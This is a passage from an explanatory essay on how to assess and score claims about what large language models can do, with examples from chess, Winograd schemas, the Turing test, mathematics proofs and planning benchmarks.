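# How well calibrated are assessments of what large language models can do?

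## What would it mean for a capability assessment to be calibrated?

A capability assessment is a claim about which tasks an AI model can do, how often it succeeds and under what conditions. People base these claims on tests or on experience using the model. Developers make them when they release a model, governments when they decide whether to regulate one, and hospitals and law firms when they decide whether to buy one. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, assessors have credited large language models with abilities that did not hold up in use, and have ruled out abilities that models showed within a year or two. An assessor is calibrated when the probabilities they give to such claims match the share that prove true.

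A large language model is a program that continues a given text. It works in tokens, units of about a short word or part of one. Its core is a mathematical function that developers fit to enormous collections of text. Given a list of tokens, the function returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the list, and runs the function again. Because of the randomness, a model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

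A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without the working answered "sugar cube" and explained fluently why the clues fitted. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. This working uses tokens, so testers set a token budget, the maximum a model may use on one task. A model that runs out halfway through a good solution scores zero, as does a model that never found a way to start.

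On its own, a model only produces text. Developers wrap it in a harness (or scaffold), software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can search the web, run code or work at a task for hours. Users often cannot see what the harness contributes. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe a chatbot that calls an outside search system without showing the user that it does so.

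Most published assessments rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A classic one, MNIST, consists of small images of handwritten digits, and current methods name about 99.87% of them correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that such a score supports an estimate of how the model would do on further items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough, though weaker versions of these conditions may suffice. Anyone who wants to conclude that machines can now read handwriting has to add assumptions and defend them.

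### The full form of a capability claim

Harding and Sharadin ask what would settle the everyday claim "this model is able to do X". Their running example is Kevin, an invented man who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He could judge one vase correctly by luck, so he has to judge many. He could also have the skill and still do badly in poor light or with only two seconds per vase. A usable claim about Kevin therefore gives his success rate and the circumstances. Likewise, a usable claim about a language model gives its success rate on a particular class of task under particular conditions.

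A published score for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to the full form. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests models on repairing real software, it averaged 80.8% pass@1 over 25 trials at its highest reasoning setting. Pass@1 is the chance of success in one try. The chance of at least one success in k tries (pass@k) can be much higher, and the chance of success in all k tries (pass^k) can be much lower. A careful reader would still need to know the harness and the token budget.

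Saying that a model "can" or "cannot" do a task leaves out how often it succeeds and under what conditions. For how often, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task within a given computing budget. Above the upper threshold, the model solves the task dependably, which excludes lucky guesses. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, it practically never solves it. A model that succeeds three times in ten falls between them, so one honest observer could report that it can do the task and another that it cannot. The right upper threshold depends on the use. A success rate of ninety per cent may be plenty for sorting film reviews, but Harding and Sharadin note that for a dangerous ability, one situation in which the model succeeds may be enough to worry about.

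*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present only if the average score, over a range of questions and prompt wordings, stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. A single failed item counts only as an observation, because an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers can cause the failure.

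Published research often leaves these details out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the test, and 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on. To illustrate how details get lost, they describe a clinical team that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning, tools or web search. The team writes in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI does. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit measures missing information, and it remains unknown how many of the conclusions would change with a stronger model.

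### Calibration and the Brier score

Stating a claim in its full form also makes it possible to score. For example, an assessor might predict that by the end of 2027 some public model will solve at least 80% of a named set of planning tasks, in one try and without tools. Anyone can later check whether that happened, but nobody can settle whether "language models can plan". An assessor who assigns probabilities to many such predictions is well calibrated if they come true about as often as those probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten of the predictions given 70% come true.

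The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the assessor gave to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An assessor who gives 100% to every true claim and 0% to every false one scores 0, and one who gives 50% to every claim always scores 0.25.

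Suppose an assessor gives each of ten possible achievements of language models a 10% chance, and six occur. Each of the six contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the other four contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The total is 4.90, so the score, which is the average, is 0.49. That is about twice as bad as the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24. When an assessor gives every claim the same probability, the score is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between that probability and the share of claims that came true, and the second depends only on that share. Here the first part is (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.25 and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An assessor who said 60% would have the same second part and no gap, so the difference between the two scores is due entirely to miscalibration.

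The person who said 60% ten times was perfectly calibrated but could not tell the six predictions that came true from the four that did not. An assessor who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the other four would have had a Brier score of 0.01. Calibration is therefore a minimum standard, and a useful assessor also has to discriminate between predictions that will come true and those that will not.

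Ten claims are also a short record, and achievements in AI are rarely independent. If each had an independent 10% chance, six or more of the ten would occur about once in 7,000 such sets. But one new training method can deliver several achievements in the same year, so an assessor who didn't foresee that method may score badly on six claims at once. A bad score on related claims can therefore reflect one large mistake at least as easily as six separate ones.

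People confuse several probabilities here. A hospital's assessor may be 90% sure that a model summarises at least 80% of discharge letters correctly. Calibration in the sense used here concerns the 90%, which is the assessor's confidence in a claim about the model's performance. The model may also report its own confidence in a particular summary, and whether that confidence is trustworthy is a separate question about the model's calibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's confidence into confidence that one given answer is right and confidence about how often the model would be right if it answered the same question many times.

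### Two directions of error

The Brier score does not distinguish overestimates of capability from underestimates, even though the two errors affect different people. An assessor who gives a 90% probability to each of ten achievements, of which four occur, scores 0.49, as does one who gives 10% to each of ten achievements, of which six occur.

| Error | What the assessor claimed | What was true | Who bears the cost |
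|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | The model can do the task | It succeeds less often, or only under test conditions | People who rely on its work: patients, clients, firms that dropped the human check |
| Underestimate | The model cannot do the task | It succeeds under conditions the assessor did not try | People exposed to misuse that nobody prepared for; workers caught unready; people who go without a useful tool |

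Policymakers face the same trade-off, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Asking assessors to be cautious doesn't tell them whether to err high or low, because the safer error depends on the decision. According to the same report, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices to develop biological or chemical weapons. A modest probability was enough reason to act. A hospital considering whether to remove the human check on a model's work, however, needs near certainty that the model can do the job. An honest probability is useful for both decisions, but an assessor who adjusts it to be safe for one misleads whoever has to make the other.

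*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two habits behind these errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily. Anthropodenial, as the primatologist Frans de Waal called it, is dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human way.

### Competence and performance

When a model fails a test, an assessor has to decide what the failure shows about the model. Psychologists and linguists faced the same problem with people and animals. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and they fail to follow sentences with several nested clauses.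 They know the grammar but make these errors because of limits on attention or working memory. When the same speakers fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

Better experiments can separate the two cases. Infants expect unsupported objects to fall, but their clumsiness hides this, because they drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity. Psychologists detected the expectation with a test that needs no control of the hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking English even if it could learn a language, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed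 even when he didn't need to speak, the conclusion that chimpanzees lack the competence for language became much safer.

Firestone asks for comparisons between humans and machines that are "species-fair" in this sense. Fairness of this kind can change the result of a comparison between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) retell the episode in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* and define competence, without using the word "knowledge", as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under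 ideal conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a partial safeguard against excusing every failure a model makes. An obstacle counts as an excuse only if it demonstrably lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Having to comment on grammar meets both conditions when the test is of grammatical knowledge. Hu and Frank found that models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask the models which sentence is better. Independence from the ability can be harder to judge. Models that solved letter puzzles of the type "ABC becomes ABE" did worse once researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting,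 at which the models were poor. More test runs will not settle whether counting is part of the ability, because that depends on how the ability is defined.

Some machine failures remain even when the comparison with people is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes are the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Firestone checked whether the usual human advantages, such as sharper eyesight or a freer choice of answers, could explain the gap, and found that they did not apply. The finding holds for networks of that design and date, and doesn't show that machines in general fail at the task.

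Assessors can also accept claims about human competence on too little evidence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word anthropofabulation for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that in grammar tests, this bias might mean demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing human mistakes as lapses in performance rather than competence. The remedy may be to excuse some of the network's errors too, or to count the human ones, depending on how far human competence exceeds human performance.

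### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

According to Harding and Sharadin, most practitioners assume that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. One example is enough to prove such a claim, but to refute it an assessor would have to show that the model fails under every set of conditions, including prompts, tools and budgets that nobody has tried. A fair success therefore shows that the model has the ability under the test's conditions, while a failure shows only that this test did not bring the ability out. Millière and Rathkopf, for example, cite experiments in which the same model scored higher on difficult mathematics and science when researchers let it produce more tokens of reasoning.

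That argument depends heavily on the word "fair". Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he separates worn vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A similar problem arose with BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed that three crude rules could largely account for the scores. One rule was that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. BERT performed worse on sentences for which the rules give the wrong answer.

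A single success does not establish how often a model will succeed. Yang and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and compared the true success rate with the result of a single try. The true rates spanned the whole range, both for questions that a model got wrong on the single try and for those it got right.

Suppose 60% of the models that have an ability pass a test for it, and 5% of the models without it pass by luck. A pass multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05), and a failure multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.40 ÷ 0.95). If the answers have leaked and half of the models without the ability pass too, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.2 (0.60 ÷ 0.50), which makes it very weak evidence of the ability.

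Five independent failures on the clean test would reduce the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of about 76, which is strong evidence that the model lacks it. The failures have to occur under different conditions, though, as when researchers taught Nim signs instead of speech. Five runs with the same prompt and the same short token budget aren't independent, because whatever obstacle spoiled the first would affect the rest.

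*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that when a developer tests its own model, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of it. Developers should publish the result as a lower bound and describe their elicitation, which is the effort they put into prompts, tools and training to bring out the model's best performance. A score that rests on leaked answers or a lucky shortcut is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

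## What does success at tasks once thought to require human intelligence show?

A model that passes a fair test can do the task in the test. AI researchers have often hoped to conclude much more, and since the 1950s they have looked for a task that only a generally intelligent machine could do. They have proposed playing chess, holding a conversation and interpreting pronouns, all of which machines now do well, and most recently doing mathematics.

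### Chess and the inference from people to machines

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to discuss poetry.

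In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, as Friedel (2026) recounts in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. That was thirty years after Simon's deadline, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already called Hofstadter's prediction disproved after a 1996 match that Kasparov won. Davis pointed out in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the program could not answer elementary questions about the game, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

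Even if people need general intelligence to do a task, a machine's success at it does not show that the machine has general intelligence. That conclusion would follow only if *anything* that does the task needs general intelligence, and evidence about people cannot establish that. Inferring general intelligence from a single skill works fairly well among people, because a person who plays strong chess can also recognise a chess piece and talk about the game. Those abilities come together in a human brain, but an engineer can build one without the others.

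Believing the first step leads to errors in both directions. Hofstadter believed it, so he ruled out a program that could beat everyone at chess but do nothing else, and he underestimated what a narrow machine could do. Kasparov made the opposite error after Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game of their 1996 match. He had thought a computer would never make such a move, and in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* he called it his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

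Researchers later used the term "AI-complete" for tasks they thought a machine would need general intelligence to do. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with NP-complete problems, and people applied it to computer vision and language understanding. Mathematicians can prove that every problem in NP translates into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. But nobody has proved anything similar about vision or language, and Deep Blue's method of searching through chess moves does not provide a way to hold a conversation.

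How much a success should change an assessor's mind depends on how often machines without general intelligence could do the same. Suppose that 90% of generally intelligent machines would beat the world chess champion. If only 1% of other machines could, a win multiplies the odds that a machine is generally intelligent by 90. If half of them could, it multiplies the odds by 1.8. Before 1997, people had little basis for the 1% figure except that they found chess hard themselves.

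### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted a task that no machine could do by a trick. In 2010 he proposed pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. Readers take "it" to mean the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second, apparently because they know about objects and containers. Levesque named the sentences Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. Testers use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" works only half the time.

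*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how language models came to do well on a test meant to measure common sense. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a language model trained further on similar problems reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to build the test, concluded with their colleagues that it had been easy for people and easy to score, as they had hoped, but had failed as a measure of common sense. The models had learned enough patterns from text to choose the right noun, but the researchers found little evidence that the same models could reason consistently about everyday situations. They traced the mistake to an assumption that if people do a task by one method, machines must use it too.

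Their conclusion about common sense is based on models from the early 2020s, so it isn't evidence against current ones. Their criticism of the test still applies because it concerns the test's content. The schemas cover only pronouns whose referents appear in the text, and almost none involve one person's knowledge of what another believes.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human. If interrogators could not tell them apart, he argued, there would be no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

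Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator talked to a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. They gave two language models either a minimal instruction to seem human or a detailed persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short messages and does not pretend to know much. For comparison, they included GPT-4o with the minimal instruction and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

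| Machine | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instruction | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instruction | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person, and so more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. They were not simply guessing, since they usually recognised ELIZA. The persona doubled the rate at which they picked GPT-4.5, so the claim that GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test is true only when the model is given the persona.

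Interrogators rarely tested intelligence as Turing imagined it. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. They tended to be right more often when they judged a witness human because of something the witness *didn't* know. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness directly and intelligence at most indirectly. The test still provides good evidence that a model can stand in for a stranger in a short chat without the other person noticing, a narrower claim that has practical consequences.

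*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a later trial in Finnish. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. But 36 games are too few to rule out that judges in general would be right about two times in three.

### Olympiad problems and open problems

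Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties because a proof is either valid or not, however human it sounds. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students in which about 8% of contestants win gold, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard in 2024 with 28 points out of 42. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' 4.5 hours. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded the answers but did not examine the system. Google had given it a collection of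 good solutions and some general hints. Willison (2025) noted on his weblog that OpenAI's model got the same score on the same five problems.

Scores on harder problems rose even faster. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but errors in the original problems could explain only part of the rise.

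Open problems remove the worry that a model has seen the answer in its training data. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that the code compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct.

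Two more claims followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force.

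Outsiders have checked the Riemann proof unusually thoroughly. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people must also check that this statement matches the real problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes two organisations from the Lean community that certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed the formal statement of either November proof, but for the Riemann hypothesis the certification contradicts this and is more direct evidence.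 For the November paper on Navier–Stokes, the same newspaper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also found no outside check, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident that the proof was correct, an assessment that others can later score.

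A correct proof does not show how much of the work the model did or how reliably it could do it again. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and he credits Claude with key steps that he does not yet fully understand. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster, who was also working on the equations, believes the company knew about his approach, while OpenAI denies using his prompts or proofs. The company ran about 10,000 copies of its model on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at a cost that NPR puts at $6–10 million. It had also set the model to work on every other open prize problem. The result shows what a model can achieve with an enormous budget, but it is little evidence of how likely the model is to solve an open problem in one attempt.

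### When is it fair to move the standard?

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in 2004 as a recurring pattern in AI research. Hofstadter gave an example in February 1996, just after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times, in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He explained that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), writing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap. Both men agreed that the machine played superb chess by an unhuman method,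 but they disagreed about whether to call this thinking, which a capability assessment doesn't need to settle.

Changing the standard for success is sometimes a fair correction of a bad test, and the clearest evidence of this is an objection made before the result. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for Winograd schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Scores rose much as he had predicted eight years later, so the researchers who then rejected their own test were not inventing an excuse. Critics of the Turing test had likewise argued since 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled.

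An objection raised afterwards can also be fair if it identifies a missing ability that someone can test, as Davis's question about the bishop does. McDermott also accepted that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent, since it couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

He rejected the complaint that the machine merely searched "blindly" through moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the neurons in a human brain are just as blind. People also have little idea how they find their own moves. A grandmaster might be unconsciously comparing the position with 10,000 remembered ones. An objection that would also disqualify people once scientists understood how brains work is no reason to discount what a machine has done.

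Refusing to update means leaving one's expectations unchanged after a surprise. In 1996, McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players, and he admitted his error when Deep Blue won the next year. Hofstadter conceded chess but then said music and literature were beyond computers because they require a soul. He had just been wrong about which activities need a mind, so he had reason to be less sure about these. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue as no more important than a pocket calculator because he held that human intelligence requires consciousness. That view doesn't depend on what machines can do, so no chess result could have changed it, and it doesn't help predict what machines will do next.

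Maynard told NPR that mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes wanted to understand the equations, not only to answer the question. Gómez-Serrano said that OpenAI's paper had not yet taught them much. These are fair complaints about the proof's value to mathematics, but they do not weaken the evidence that a model can produce a correct proof of an open problem.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. The usual explanation is that natural selection refined sight and movement over many millions of years, so people use them without conscious effort and don't notice how complex they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not well adapted to it. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher,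 added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. A programmer could therefore write down the rules of checkers but not the rules for recognising a face.

Language models fit this pattern only in part. Kocijan and colleagues observed that AI systems had more trouble with concrete events, such as a pot falling off a counter, than with abstract questions, such as whether a machine could be conscious. But models now resolve pronouns and make small talk, which people also do without effort, and many of their weaknesses don't involve perception or movement. Models may have failed the shuffled-alphabet puzzles described earlier because these involve counting, a skill that is recent in evolutionary terms and that people find easy.

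The fit is poor partly because Minsky's obstacle matters less to a system that learns from examples. Nobody has to write down the rules of conversation if a model can extract them from billions of sentences. A language model's strengths may depend more on how much relevant text exists for a task, and on whether developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, as they can in much of mathematics. Neither condition has much to do with how hard people find a task, so human difficulty is a poor guide to where a language model will fail. This account is still a conjecture, but it would explain why a model can write olympiad proofs but miscount letters.

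## Can language models plan?

Language models kept failing at planning for years after they could write fluent prose, even though software can check a plan as strictly as a formal proof. AI researchers use "planning" more narrowly than most people do. In a planning task, the planner receives a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Most planning tests for language models use classical planning, in which a single agent can see everything that matters and every action has a known effect.

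Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions that change them. In a delivery domain, a fact might be that a truck is in London, and driving it elsewhere would change that fact. A second file describes the task by listing the objects, the starting state and the goal.

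Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, set out the usual definition of a plan. A state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set of facts it makes false, del(a). The agent may perform a in state s only if

pre(a) ⊆ s

and doing so produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is the old state minus the facts in del(a) and plus the facts in add(a). A sequence of actions is a plan if the agent may perform each one in the state that the earlier ones have produced, and if the final state contains every fact in the goal.

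A program can apply this definition mechanically, and researchers often use one called VAL. Such a program takes the actions in order and checks that the preconditions of each are among the current facts. If any are missing, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it updates the facts and goes on to the next action. Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Ten blocks can be arranged in towers on a table in about 59 million ways, and nobody knows a general planning method that is fast in every case.

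### A tower of three blocks

Blocksworld, the classic planning domain, has a robot hand that moves blocks one at a time. Each block stands on a table or on another block. An empty hand can pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block, provided the block it takes has nothing on top. A hand holding a block can put it down on the table or stack it on a block that has nothing on top.

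Suppose that C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan solves the task:

| Step | Action | What the checker must find first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
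| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists. C must come off A before A can move onto B, and B must move onto C. Each of the three blocks must be lifted and placed at least once, which takes six actions.

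Someone who tries to achieve the goal one half at a time has to undo the first half to achieve the second. If the hand starts with A on B, it unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B, which takes four actions. But B still has to go onto C, so the hand must take A off again and rebuild, for a total of ten actions. Starting with B on C takes only two actions, since both blocks are clear, but C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three. The hand has to take the whole tower apart and rebuild, again for a total of ten. Textbooks call this the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. To avoid it, a solver has to consider how each step towards one half of the goal affects the other half.

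Putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up also avoids the trap, without requiring that foresight. This rule always works and needs at most four actions per block, although its plans may be longer than necessary. Most tests accept any valid plan, so a model that has learned the rule from its training text can do well at Blocksworld without comparing alternatives.

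### PlanBench and the argument that models retrieve plans

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University developed PlanBench, a benchmark consisting mostly of Blocksworld and its variants. Early models did poorly on the ordinary tasks and failed almost completely on obfuscated versions.

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a task with random strings. "Stack" might become "qx4", and "A is on B" might become "v7t k2 m9". Every precondition and effect keeps the same structure, so anyone with the list of replacements could translate a plan for one version into a plan for the other. A conventional planning program treats names only as labels, so it does equally well on both.

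Kambhampati argued from such results that language models retrieve and adapt similar text from their training data instead of working out plans, and so fail when the familiar words are missing. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 position paper he wrote with colleagues, proposed pairing a model with an external checker that tests each plan the model suggests. If a plan fails, the software reports the fault to the model, which tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out. The checker had to be a separate program because models in experiments had not reliably improved their plans by criticising them.

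The case for a checker does not depend on the retrieval theory. A model that reasons from the rules but makes a mistake in one plan out of twenty would still need a checker wherever a bad plan would cause serious problems.

It is less clear what a failure under obfuscation shows. People also rely on the meanings of words, and most would find Blocksworld harder if "stack" were renamed "qx4". By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, such a failure may not count against a model's ability to plan, since reading unfamiliar symbols seems at least partly independent of planning. A model that fails only the obfuscated version evidently relies on the names, but it may still be able to plan when the names are meaningful. Success on the obfuscated version is more informative, because it is hard to explain as retrieval of similar wording.

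The first reasoning models weakened the retrieval theory. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, on PlanBench. The model solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld tasks. It scored much lower on the obfuscated versions, though well above the near-zero scores of earlier models. The paper called this a "quantum improvement" but noted that o1 was still far from solving the whole benchmark. A follow-up that added scheduling problems, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that the gains required a lot of computation and came without any guarantee that a given answer was right. Adding an external checker provided that guarantee and improved performance.

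### Language models against planning programs

PlanBench tasks are small by the standards of planning research. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a harder test, which compared language models with classical planners, programs that take any task written in PDDL and search through possible states for a solution. The researchers extended the test to newer models in May 2026.

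They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and one of the planners needed 1,438 actions for a task about passenger lifts. Each model received the PDDL files, general instructions, a checklist of common mistakes, and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The researchers set no token limit below the provider's default. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long.

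| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
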